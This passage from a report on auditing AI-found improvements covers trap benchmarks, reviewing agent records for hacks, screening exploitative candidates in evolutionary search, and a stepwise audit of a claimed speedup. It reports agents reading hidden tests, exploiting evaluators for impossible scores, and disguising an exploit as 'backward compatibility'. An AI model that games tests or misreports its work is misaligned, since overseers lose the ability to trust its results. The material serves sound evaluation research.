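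Every recorded access happened, but not every one shows bad faith. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't tell the agent to stay out. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The figures in the first column are therefore better evidence of what agents do when they can read an answer key than of how often they break rules.

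Exploitation rates also vary greatly from trap to trap. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found that four of the models exploited between 78 and 100 per cent of the impossible tasks on *ImpossibleBench*, but at most 2 per cent of the tasks on *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted files and the lowest on *ImpossibleBench*. A model may also recognise a trap, as Fable 5.2 seemed to do in peralice's experiment.

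Traps mainly measure how an agent tends to behave, so they can help a company choose an agent before a search. A trap can provide evidence about a particular winner only if the company includes it in the search itself. For example, the company could add a sixth list with a deliberately wrong stored answer and leave that list out of the score. A program that reproduced the wrong answer would almost certainly have copied it.

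### Reading the whole record

A reviewer who reads the agent's commands and code can find an exploit that nobody planned for. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, built at Meta to measure how well language models do this. It contains 169 records of AI research tasks, each with at least one hack. The median record has 264 commands and over a million characters, and only one of its commands is part of a hack. The reviewing model has to list the numbers of the offending commands.

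In 41 records, the agent produced the hack itself. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert a hack into a real record and change the later output to match. Two other models checked the result, and people resolved cases where those two models disagreed.

Li and colleagues score reviewers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the reviewer's listed commands that are hacks) with recall (the share of all hacks that the reviewer lists). Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 of 64.9 out of 100. Meta's Muse Wonder reached 61.5, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53.

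An F1 score of 65 reflects innocent commands flagged as well as hack commands missed, so it doesn't mean that the reviewer missed a third of the hacks. If a hack consists of one command, and the reviewer lists it along with an innocent one, the F1 for that record is 67. Claude Opus 5's average recall was 73 per cent. The natural examples may also be easier than average, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates, and hacks it overlooked never entered the collection.

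Every record contains a hack, so HackBench can't measure how often a reviewer accuses an honest agent. This matters when exploits are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 winners are exploits, and a reviewer catches 7 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest winners. The company then has about 50 false alarms to investigate along with the 7 real cases.

Reviewers do better on short, simple work. Gabor and colleagues found that on unambiguous contest problems, GPT-5 missed no known exploits and made one false accusation. They expected larger programs to be harder to review. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, older Claude models caught 86 to 89 per cent of exploits on contest problems but 42 to 65 per cent in larger software projects. One agent described its exploit as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

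Detecting an attempt to cheat doesn't show whether it raised the score. *BenchShield* (2026) reports hacking in 314 of 456 runs, but ordinary records linked almost none of the attempts to the score. The company has to record both what the agent types and what happens inside the evaluator to establish that link. Even a perfect review of the record won't identify a lucky timing, because the agent did nothing wrong.

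### Screening candidates before they become parents

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search system that tries to stop exploits from spreading to later candidates. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code. If this agent judges that the code exploits the evaluator, the system bars the candidate from becoming a parent.

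The test problem was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Without screening, the stronger of two models produced scores above 10 billion.

These scores are impossible. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, so their squared radii add up to at most 1/π. The radii of 26 circles therefore can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues removed scores above 3 from the unscreened results before comparing those results with the screened ones.

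| Model | Sees search history | Flagged | Candidates, screened / unscreened | Best score, screened / unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 568 / 742 | 2.631 / 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 338 / 452 | 2.636 / 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 0% | 87 / 90 | 2.612 / 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 0% | 101 / 110 | 2.627 / 2.636 |

With the stronger model, unscreened searches did at least as well as screened ones once the impossible scores were removed, so the table doesn't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that screening helped that model. Both kinds of search had the same token budget, and screening left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates. The weaker model lost less than a tenth of its candidates, and there were only two runs per condition, so its lower scores with screening may be chance.

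The result is surprising because an exploit should have dominated the unscreened searches. The system kept at most five programs in each of five groups, and 70 per cent of the time it chose a parent from the top fifth of a group, which in a full group is a single program. A program with a score of 10 billion would have been the parent of most later candidates in its group, yet the searches found excellent packings. On a problem without a known limit, the company couldn't have discarded the exploits so easily.

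Screening can matter more when the score directly rewards a defect. Li and colleagues also built a loop that writes benchmarks for AI research agents and selects for versions on which other models score badly, so a benchmark with impossible tasks would rank very well. Five reviews, including one for whether the tasks are feasible, check each version before it can become a parent. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest solver score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility review. The loop went back to the third version and later produced one that scored 43.5 and passed every review.

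A screen also selects for exploits that it can't detect. If it catches 90 per cent of exploits and the search produces 50, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 per cent. That exploit may have the highest score in the archive, so the winner still needs a separate audit.

### When the audit shares the evaluator's weakness

An audit can be separate from the evaluator and still have the same bias. Suppose differences in an evaluator's scores come in equal parts from real quality, a bias toward long answers, and noise. If all three are normally distributed and a winner scores 6 points above average, about 2 points come from each. An audit with the same length bias but new noise will show a gain of 4 points, which looks like good confirmation. An audit without that bias will show the real gain of 2 points.

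In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent.

One diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, measured how much a response looked like a lawyer's work. It used the same three features as the reward and depended almost entirely on length. During training, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. The rise correctly reflected that the responses looked more lawyerly, but nearly all of them now had the same score, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

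A second diagnostic checked whether citations had a plausible format. All 12 case names that Sahoo and Shenk extracted after training passed, including some that were incomplete or might not exist. The reward gave no credit for an answer, so counting the responses that ended in "yes" or "no" would have revealed the main failure immediately.

The experiment used one training run and capped responses at 256 tokens. Many answers may be missing because the model reached the cap, so it's unclear whether the model learned to avoid answering. Either way, rewarding length made the responses less useful, and a diagnostic based on length couldn't show this.

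Using a different model as the auditor is only a partial solution. Prasad and colleagues had GLM-5.2 review all their runs, and it agreed with the two original judges 94 and 96 per cent of the time. But all three models read the same evidence, including the hidden scores. On the coin-flip task, where hacking was less clearly defined, the original judges put the hacking rate at 12 and 21 per cent. Agreement would have been stronger evidence if one judge had seen only the code and another only the scores.

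In Li and colleagues' benchmark-writing loop, one model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and carried out the reviews. A model outside the loop scored 39.1 on the version Muse Spark had found hard, close to Muse Spark's own 43.5. This shows that the tasks were hard for other models too, but not that they were good tasks, since Muse Spark was also the reviewer.

### When audit results return to the search

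Even a well-designed audit loses its value if its results feed back into the search. If the company audits its top 100 candidates and keeps the one with the best audit result, the audit becomes the evaluator in a second search, and selection inflates that result too.

Information from an audit can also return to the search through people. If an engineer reads the results of a failed audit, changes the instructions and restarts the search, the next candidates will reflect what the audit tests. Repeating this many times produces candidates that pass whether or not they are better. The query budgets that Dwork and colleagues proposed slow this process, but they protect only against fitting to particular test items.

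*EPOCH*'s final test and the outside models in Li and colleagues' benchmark loop avoid the problem because their results don't go back to the search. Srinivasan and Paragiri's judge can send the agent back to work with new instructions, which may produce better candidates but also makes the judge part of the search. A company can use both kinds of audit, as long as it keeps at least one for the end and replaces that audit's test items afterwards.

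### Auditing a 5-point gain

Suppose the company's loop has timed 200 rewrites of the sorting program once each. The best one saves 5 per cent of the original running time on the five stored lists. Earlier measurements show that a single result has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

The first check is arithmetic. If all 200 rewrites were exactly as fast as the original, the best would still appear to save about 5.5 per cent. Luck could therefore explain the whole gain, and the company should proceed in order of cost:

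1. **Run it again.** The company times the original and the winner alternately, 20 times each, so that a hot or busy machine affects both. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points. A result near zero points to luck, and the audit can stop. A result near 2 means that most of the gain was luck but some of it repeats. Suppose the saving stays at 5.
2. **Break it up.** The reruns already contain a time for each list, and the operating system can report memory use. If one list takes 25 per cent less time and the other four show no change, the program may recognise that list. If memory use has tripled, the program has gained speed at the expense of something the evaluator omits.
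3. **Change only the clock.** The company runs the same five lists again and times them from another machine. If the saving disappears, the program has probably tampered with the original timer. Changing the lists at the same time would make this result ambiguous.
4. **Change the lists.** With the outside clock still in place, the company times several hundred new lists and checks that the outputs are correct. If the saving disappears on lists of the same kind, the program fits the original five. If it remains on random lists but becomes a loss on customers' nearly sorted lists, the evaluator has left out part of the target.
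5. **Read the code and the record.** This takes longest, so it's most useful after one of the earlier checks has failed and the company needs to find the cause. A very large gain would justify doing it sooner.

A winner that passes the first four checks probably does save about 5 per cent on the kinds of list the company tried. If the winner fails and the company repairs its evaluator, the next audit will need new lists, because the company will have used the results from the old ones to make the repair.

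### Comparing the designs

None of these studies applied all six designs to the same winners, so there is no sound way to rank the designs by how many false gains they catch. Gabor and colleagues compared model judges with hidden tests on the same runs, but only on contest problems. Prasad and colleagues had hidden scores and judges' verdicts for the same runs, but the judges had seen the scores. The costs below come from the studies that report them.

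| Design | Failure it detects | Blind spot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-seed reruns | Lucky scores | Anything that repeats, including special-casing, a changed clock and omitted qualities | Ten runs per finalist and ten of the original |
| Second evaluator or new data | Fit to the old test items, and flaws in the old checker if the new one is independent | Flaws that both evaluators share, and the cause of a lost gain | New test items and sometimes a new checker |
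| Breaking up the average | Losses in one part that gains elsewhere hide | Parts that nobody listed and qualities that nobody recorded | Very little if the evaluator keeps separate results |
| Traps | An agent's tendency to use one kind of exploit | Other exploits, and usually whether a particular winner is sound | About $1 per run, plus building the traps |
| Review of the full record | Exploits visible in the agent's code or commands | Luck, omitted qualities, and hacks that the reviewer overlooks | Reading about a million characters per run |
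| Screening before parenthood | Exploits that later candidates might copy | Exploits that fool the reviewer, which the search then favours | Up to a quarter of the candidates on the same budget |
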